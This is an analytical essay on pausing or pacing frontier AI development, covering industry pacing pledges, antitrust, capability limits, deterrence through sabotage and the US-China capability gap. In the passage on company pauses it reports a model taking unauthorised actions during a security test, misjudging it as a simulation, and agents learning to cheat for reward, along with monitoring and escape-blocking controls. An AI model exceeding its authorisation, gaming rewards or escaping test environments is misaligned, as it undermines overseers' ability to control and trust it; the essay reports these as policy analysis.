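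A rough calculation shows how much a halt would have to reduce the risk of human extinction to be justified. About 60 million people die each year, out of about 8 billion. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year halt would then result in 60 million more deaths, but it would save more lives than that if it cut the chance of extinction by over 0.75 percentage points. A cut of 10 points would justify a halt of about thirteen years, and a cut of 0.1 points would justify one of less than two months. Counting future generations would justify much longer halts.

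The case is therefore much weaker for anyone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a moratorium serves a state's interests only if the state considers losing control harmful enough. They cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control. The researchers were giving opinions in 2023 about systems that did not exist, but their answers make it hard to treat the risk as negligible.

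Someone who is confident that superintelligence can be controlled still has to deal with the dangers of war and of concentrated power at home, but neither danger necessarily calls for a halt. If superintelligence were controllable, countries could try to build it together, as in some proposals that Katzke and Futerman mention, and share the power and the benefits.

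## The case for slowing only together

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that frontier development might have to slow down for safety, but that a company slowing down alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead.

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of the next one and stops for a year. If the second company keeps its old speed, it reaches the leader's stopping point after three months and goes past it. The pause has then delayed the frontier by three months, and the remaining nine months don't delay it any further. A different company is now in front. To slow the frontier by more than its lead, a company needs its rivals to slow down too.

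### Two proposals in June

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, set out this position on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*. Their main concern was recursive self-improvement. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Clark and Favaro say the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People were still choosing which problems to work on.

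Clark and Favaro wanted the world to have the option of slowing down or temporarily pausing, so that safety research and public institutions could catch up. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow its own work, or stop it for a time, if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. This was an expectation rather than a promise, and it depended on a checking system that nobody had built. Clark and Favaro added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but they left all three open. They accepted that one company could pause immediately, but thought this would change who was in front without starting the wider discussion that the world needs.

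The day before, OpenAI had published a plan in which democratic governments would set the rules, whereas Anthropic imagined developers checking on one another. OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", according to The Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026).

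### "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier", the statement that employees of the leading companies published on 28 July, combined the two positions. Its one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, and the total soon passed 1,200.

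Amodei and Clark signed the statement, as did Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki) and Meta (Shengjia Zhao). Figures in Mowshowitz (2026), *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, suggest that about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. Employees of Musk's SpaceX were notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios.

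The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause". Their own comments varied widely. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague promised to fight any permanent pause.

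Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI could kill everyone, praised this vagueness because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording hid the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a modest or an overwhelming chance of disaster, someone would close it immediately. The signatures are good evidence that senior people at rival companies think a slowdown may become necessary, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on when to start one.

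### Pauses that companies made alone

Two companies had meanwhile stopped some of their work without waiting for others. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its work for two weeks. It also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved.

Around the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model initially believed it was in a simulation, and still believed this after finding evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

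Both companies added controls. OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and trigger an automatic pause if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

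The pauses count against the strongest version of the companies' argument, that no company can stop alone without falling too far behind. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) still described Anthropic as winning the race in mid-September. However, a delay in training may take months to affect a company's products, and each company lost less ground by pausing because its main rival had also stopped some training that summer.

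### What company leaders promised on 12 September

On Saturday 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Three other industry leaders answered within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) record what each of them said:

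- Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Anthropic's one unilateral commitment was to embed outside evaluators, with offices, badges, laptops and access like an employee's.
- Musk wrote "Dario is right", with no commitment attached.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. In an interview released that day, he also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.
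- Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said that the details needed working through.

So two companies promised to let evaluators in, and none promised to slow down by a stated amount or from a stated date.

Amodei also wrote that if American companies together slowed by more than their lead over China, projects associated with the Communist Party would pull ahead. He hoped that slowing down might give safety researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities. If Scher and colleagues are right that the lead is about six months, American companies could not gain that much time by slowing on their own. They would need China to slow down too, or export controls on chips to lengthen the lead.

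Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November 2026. Early that month METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported that it was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is sensible, since publishing research secrets would speed up the race, but it leaves the public and rival companies to rely on METR's judgement.

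Anthropic also began publishing measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it would expect the numbers to shift if there were coordination on pacing. The published figures therefore describe Anthropic before any such coordination.

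An industry-wide slowdown proved harder to arrange, and eleven weeks after the September announcements it was still a proposal. In October Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree. On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

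### Money

A company that slows down risks losing customers to a rival with a better model, and a great deal of money is at stake. Anthropic was recently valued at $965 billion, according to Dawn (2026). Karpf notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. People who buy shares at such prices will expect rapid growth.

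The planned share sale has also made some observers suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for the sale only days before its June call for a pause mechanism. The timing alone proves little, because a warning that Anthropic's technology is powerful might attract investors, but a warning that the company may have to stop developing it might put them off. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's offering is better evidence of a willingness to make some sacrifice, although OpenAI could still go public later or raise money privately.

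### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors that limit what they sell. A company may decide alone to release a weaker product or delay a release, but if rivals agree to do so, customers can argue that the companies conspired to deprive them of something better. The law therefore makes it easier to slow down alone than together, though the companies say they need to slow down together.

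State lawmakers had already asked for such an agreement on 3 September, when the sponsors of frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to set up a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for government. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for the companies to negotiate the framework jointly and let third parties verify it. The lawmakers expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not offer the framework as a replacement for legislation.

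Amodei asked the federal government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or for legislation before addressing safety. Both can be right, because a company might need a waiver only for agreements with its rivals.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The September statements contained no common limit or date, so they look more like a shared opinion than a bargain. But a real pacing agreement would contain both, which would give a future plaintiff more evidence.

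In November, most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Regulators could use such guidance to tell companies which safety talks are acceptable. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal.

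### Promises without penalties

Companies can easily change voluntary promises that become hard to keep. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing the development or release of new models if its safety measures fell behind. Dawn reports that in February 2026 the company made an exception under which it would not hold back a possibly dangerous model if competitors had nearly caught up. The exception applies the argument for slowing only together to a promise that Anthropic had originally made alone. In a letter to company heads after the July statement, Senator Sanders's office called their continued racing "a betrayal of your own stated commitments".

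In its safety policy, OpenAI pledges to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, until the company can build better controls. Nolan reported in July that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. The company did pause some training, but it was judging for itself whether the pledge applied.

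The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies reached with Trump on 29 September, has a similar weakness. It is voluntary and relies on companies to police themselves, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. Amodei says the accord encourages steps like embedded evaluators across the industry. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

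The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments. But an auditor can only check a company against the rules it has accepted. The reported terms cover controls and oversight rather than the speed of development, so a company could pass every audit while developing AI as fast as it liked.

### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a shared limit on AI capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but say developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender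 human control, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. They also think even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On that view, solving alignment would not be enough to justify going as fast as possible.

Pachocki had already suggested perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower score means a better model. A perplexity of 10, for example, means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross the next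 limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

One advantage of perplexity is that it measures what a model has learned rather than how much hardware it used. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to a limit on compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores even though they gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress.

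Kaplan published Anthropic's scores in return on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it for three reasons. The first is that it misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers train a model in two stages, first on large amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error to do tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Perplexity measures only the first stage. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in their ability to do AI research, the ability that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

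Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both traced their agents' misbehaviour over the summer partly to reinforcement learning, because a model rewarded for high scores can learn to get them by cheating. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore encourage more of the training that contributed to the misbehaviour.

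Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements, so Kaplan's objections are reasons to use them alongside perplexity rather than to abandon common limits. Someone would also have to work out which perplexity score corresponds to a dangerous level of ability relative to people.

### The charge that nobody has to act

Critics of the companies' position say that "only if everyone does" sets a condition that nobody has to meet. Every company can sincerely promise to slow down if the others do, and all of them can keep that promise without ever slowing down. The title of PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* illustrates the problem. Each company can also tell itself that its rivals are less careful than it is, but this can't be true for all of them.

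The critics disagree about regulation. Late on 12 September David Sacks, who opposes an AI regulator, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture". He meant that large companies might shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that this could happen because the leading companies already have the lawyers and security staff for a complicated certification process, while start-ups do not. Karpf also distrusts the companies, but he wants public regulation because he doesn't think the company winning a race should set its pace.

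Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the race so that others copy its safety practices, because it encourages rivals to copy the racing as well. He points out that Amodei admits a company can set a good example from second place, though less effectively, which weakens the case for keeping every bit of a lead.

The companies have a good reply on the central point. If a company's lead is short, pausing indefinitely on its own would harm the company a great deal and delay the frontier very little. A promise to slow down only if rivals do too would harm it less and could achieve more, because several such promises become a real slowdown once someone sets a common limit and a way to check it. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. That promise doesn't depend on rivals,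 although Anthropic alone would decide when it applied.

But the reply excuses a company only from a long pause, not from publishing measurements, admitting evaluators or stating in advance which limit it would accept, since none of these requires a rival to move first. Anthropic and OpenAI have each done some of this, which Sacks's accusation doesn't account for. The charge of regulatory capture is also weaker against a limit that applies only at the frontier, because such a limit would bind the largest companies and leave most start-ups alone.

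Congress could meet the companies' condition at home by setting one limit for all of them, but it could not impose that limit on their Chinese rivals. Dean Ball, who signed the July statement as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought a coordination mechanism could begin with just the United States and China. Only the two governments could bring the companies on both sides under such a mechanism.

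## Whether the first to superintelligence would dominate, and the case for deterrence

Neither government is likely to accept a common limit if it expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the other permanently. That expectation is premise 1 of the argument from China. A lead of a few months would produce lasting dominance only if it grew as AI improved itself, turned into military or economic power, overcame nuclear deterrence, and lasted.

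### How a short lead could grow

Whether the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate depends more on the size of its lead than on the date it gets there. Reaching superintelligence a week before China would not give the United States supremacy, as the policy researcher Oscar Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly suggests that, if capability is divided into numbered levels, dominance may require being at level 30 while rivals are at level 15. People who favour a race tend to assume instead that AI at some level would overpower everything weaker, including AI from the level just below.

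Recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead into a large gap in capability. Suppose one country is three months ahead when its AI takes over AI research, and progress then runs ten times as fast. When the rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader will have made thirty months of progress at the old speed, so its lead in capability will be ten times as large.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Sam Altman on the possibility of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". A decade in a year is a tenfold speed-up, while a decade in a month would turn a three-month lead into thirty years of ordinary progress, which is Aschenbrenner's upper figure for the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. Whether a lead of a few months is enough to dominate therefore depends on whether research speeds up about tenfold or more than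 a hundredfold.

Rivals can also shorten the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, partly because of distillation, in which a follower trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. A state could also steal the finished model. On the five-level scale researchers use for cybersecurity, a company at level 5 can hold off the best-resourced states. In 2025 most observers put the leading AI companies at level 2 or 3, and a company can't reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes.

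Stealing models might help China less than it seems to, because automated research takes a lot of compute. Delaney notes that China's chip shortage might keep it from competing even with the same models. AI might also help companies secure their systems, though nobody knows yet whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

### From research to military power

Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop and field new weapons much faster than anyone else. They consider this more important than any particular weapon.

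The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a country could field new weapons so quickly. He explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. A brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, production processes and "a thousand tiny policy decisions", and then the armed forces have to learn to use the swarm. Fearon suspects that the country that best reorganises its defence industry will gain the most militarily, and how well a country does this probably depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

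A lead of a few months would therefore help little with most weapons, unless robots could build factories far faster than people do. Software is the exception because it doesn't need a factory. Fearon accepts that a country could gain a great deal, at least briefly, if its AI could disable a rival's military communications while protecting its own. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides had such tools, he thinks each would trust its own systems less and might be more reluctant to start a war.

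### Nuclear deterrence

Even a large advantage in weapons or wealth might not let a country dominate a nuclear power. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy an invader's cities even while its own army is losing. Fearon compares the older kind of war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win.

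AI could change this only by enabling either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, even with superintelligence. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse the attack. If it depended on 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only about 37% of the time.

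The defender could make the attack harder still with decoys, or by choosing at random where to put its forces, since even a superintelligence can't predict a random choice without information about how it was made. A cyberattack on the weapons' control systems would probably disable them only for a while, and a state can protect those systems by disconnecting them from outside networks. Missile defence has similar problems, because a state that could no longer rely on its missiles would find another way to deliver its warheads. American missile defences already seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

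Fearon makes one large exception, for AI that could brainwash or extort a rival's leaders. He isn't sure what anyone could do about that.

Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because people can't yet conceive of it, though viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. They cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but it isn't evidence that the first superintelligence, rather than a much later one, could disarm a nuclear power.

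A bigger problem for Fearon's argument is that the threatened state may not have time to adopt his countermeasures. In a fast intelligence explosion, it might have only months. But the leader would have the same few months to prepare an attack it could never test. Delaney thinks even an ingenious attack would probably leave the other side dozens of warheads to retaliate with. A government would need extraordinary confidence in its AI to take that risk.

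### Whether dominance would last

A leader that couldn't disarm its rival would also struggle to stop the rival's AI programme. The rival might reach the same level a few months later, and the gap in capability would shrink once progress slowed for both. To stay dominant, the leader would have to use its brief superiority to keep others from catching up. Lasting dominance over nuclear powers therefore depends heavily on overcoming deterrence. Countries without nuclear weapons would have less protection, so a leader might come to dominate much of the world but not its main rival.

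The leader would also have to survive the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe: war, loss of control and the abuse of power at home. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two slower dangers: a gradual handover of power from people to AI, and a series of disruptions that ends in the collapse of society. Making AI do what its developers intend would by itself prevent only a takeover by misaligned AI, and several of the other dangers could arise long after the race was won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that dominance is less likely than supporters of a race suppose, which gives a state less reason to race against a rival that is holding back.

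Premise 1 could still be true. If the speed-up were a hundredfold or more, a lead of a few months might be enough, provided the decisive weapons were software and the rival had not yet protected its nuclear forces. With a tenfold speed-up, it is hard to see how a country could develop, build and use the necessary weapons before its rival caught up. People who treat the premise as fact are assuming both the larger speed-up and a way around nuclear deterrence that nobody has yet described.

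### Why a mistaken belief could cause a war

A government could start a war because it believes the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate, even if that belief is wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that the risk of an attack depends more on what leaders believe AI can do than on what it can actually do.

In 1995 Fearon asked why rational states fight when a negotiated deal would leave both sides better off than a war. One reason he gave is that each side has private information about its own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. The other is that states often can't commit to keeping a deal. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney argues that both reasons apply to superintelligence, especially the second. A country on the verge of superintelligence could promise to leave its rivals alone, but if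 it came to dominate them, nobody could hold it to the promise. A rival that foresaw this might prefer to attack first.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a policy based on this danger, which is the main version of the fourth reply to the argument from China. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems about to gain sole control of superintelligence, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

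Under MAD, a state deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM it threatens to stop a dangerous project before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state might begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, attack data centres with conventional weapons. The threat can work even if the victim would never learn who did it, because no state wants to spend billions of dollars on a project it expects to lose.

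Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this standoff is already emerging, because frontier AI depends on enormous data centres that states can find and damage. To make it more stable, they recommend that states tell one another which activities would provoke which response, so that a small act of sabotage serves as a warning. They also recommend that companies build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments should also be able to see what happens in one another's data centres, so that nobody attacks one that only runs chatbots.

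The strategy's other two parts are nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Under competitiveness, states use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and secure their own supply of chips. States could therefore keep improving AI. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, because they consider it the most likely route to both dominance and loss of control.

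If MAIM worked, it would weaken the argument from China, because the United States could keep China from gaining sole control of superintelligence without building it first. Even a country that had halted alone could threaten its rivals' projects. The threat would be easier to accept from a country that was holding back its own work, since sabotaging a rival while racing ahead would look like a bid for dominance.

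Delaney divides the prediction into three steps, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads. First, China expects that it would lose almost all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. Second, China does enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months. Third, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the first step a probability of about 70% and each later step about 60% if the earlier ones have happened, so the probability of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how someone can think each step is likely and still expect the prediction to be wrong.

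60% may be too high for the second step. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first if it expected to copy their work and put it to better use. Sabotage would then be counterproductive, and China would do better to spy.

### Objections to deterrence

States can't deter a superintelligence project they can't detect. Jason Ross Arnold writes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres, but that new algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Arnold worries that if China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, American officials might mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack. Or they might miss a real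 project, and China might succeed before they could respond. Spying can also make things worse, because a spy who monitors a rival's progress can steal the research too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to open their data centres to one another. They are right about the danger, but David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the remedy is circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but it needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

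Sarah Kreps, who also contributed to the RAND collection, agrees that uncertainty is the main danger, but she thinks a faster race could be safer because it would shorten the uncertain period before AGI. Her argument assumes that governments can follow one another's progress, but a race gives them a strong reason to hide it.

The threshold for an attack is also unclear. Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM has no trigger as obvious as a nuclear strike is for MAD. Companies automate AI research gradually, so a rival may never see a moment that justifies an attack. Abecassis adds that states that wait until AI research is fully automated may have too little time to act.

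The gradual automation of research at Anthropic in 2026 supports this objection, because it would be hard to name the day when a foreign government should have responded.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect, because an attack on a power grid is obviously hostile, whereas a company improving its product may not realise that a foreign government sees a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that, on most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to interrupt it.

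An attack could also start the kind of war deterrence is supposed to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training a very advanced system there. Better security at data centres could make such a strike more likely, because a state that can no longer sabotage a project quietly can stop it only by force. Three RAND researchers have called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. Even if they are right, the country under attack may not regard the sabotage as self-defence.

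MAIM also works better if AI companies remain vulnerable. Delaney points out that people who prefer MAIM to a race might not want companies to reach level 5 in cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see into their projects and disrupt them. But poor security makes it easier for thieves to copy a model, which conflicts with the strategy's aim of keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

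### Whether deterrence would stop the race

Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Abecassis points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Frontier AI will also become harder to disable if better algorithms reduce the hardware it needs and developers learn to spread training over many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to slow AI down for a time but not halt it permanently.

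Abecassis has seen something similar in tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies in an imagined crisis. The American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly. He had not yet seen an exercise in which sabotage, or even military strikes, halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and the players don't face real attacks, but the exercises are some evidence that deterrence would slow the race rather than end it.

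The RAND critics argue that a determined state might carry on despite the threat of sabotage, because giving in would also mean losing its AI project, and sabotage alone can do nothing worse than destroy that project. To make refusing worse than giving in, a rival would have to threaten something beyond the project, which brings back the risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence. A state that insisted on racing would have to spend time and money protecting its data centres, and everyone else would take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. They hope MAIM can delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

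Those years could be valuable. If development ran at half the speed, researchers would have twice as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaced it. But the standoff might produce more dangerous AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that states would train their systems to prevail over a powerful adversary, which could make the systems more inclined to seek power.

Abecassis proposes that states draw the line much earlier, when a country manufactures advanced chips or gathers enough of them in data centres to train frontier models. Other countries could monitor these activities more easily than research progress, and they would have more time to respond. Drawing the line there would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. States would then be using deterrence to enforce something close to a mutual halt, but Hendrycks and Khoja themselves doubt that wary rivals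 would accept a halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations.

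## How far China is behind, and whether the gap is closing

An American halt would cost little if China were years behind, and a great deal if China were only weeks behind. Premise 2 of the argument from China holds that China is close enough to reach superintelligence first if the United States stops. In 2026 analysts put the gap at anything from two weeks to nine months, or at 3%, partly because they were measuring different things:

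- The **lag** is the time between an American model and a Chinese model that is about as capable.
- The **score gap** is the difference between the best American and Chinese results on the same tests at one moment.
- The **compute gap** is the difference in how much compute each country's developers can use.
- The **catch-up time** is how long China would need to reach the American frontier if American developers stopped.

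Premise 2 depends on the catch-up time. Nobody can observe it, because the United States has never stopped, so analysts have to infer it from the lag, the scores and the compute.

### The lag between released models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months. The newest models in this comparison date from December 2025.

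Even reliable scores don't give an exact lag, because companies release models at irregular intervals. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored about 139 on Epoch's index. OpenAI had released o1-mini, which scored about 137, four months earlier, and o1, which scored about 143, five weeks earlier. R1 was therefore four months behind if compared with o1-mini and five weeks behind if compared with o1. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

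The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, fits such lines. It uses a method from school testing, with models in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions. It estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, based on which models solved which tasks. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability.

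CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model, and reported on 1 May that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about fourteen times as high, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

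The next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did better. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released it on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity it matched an Anthropic model that was four months older.

Most other 2026 estimates of the gap are shorter. Several cover only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best Chinese models are usually open-weight.

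- The UK AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV.
- A Mozilla report in September put the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
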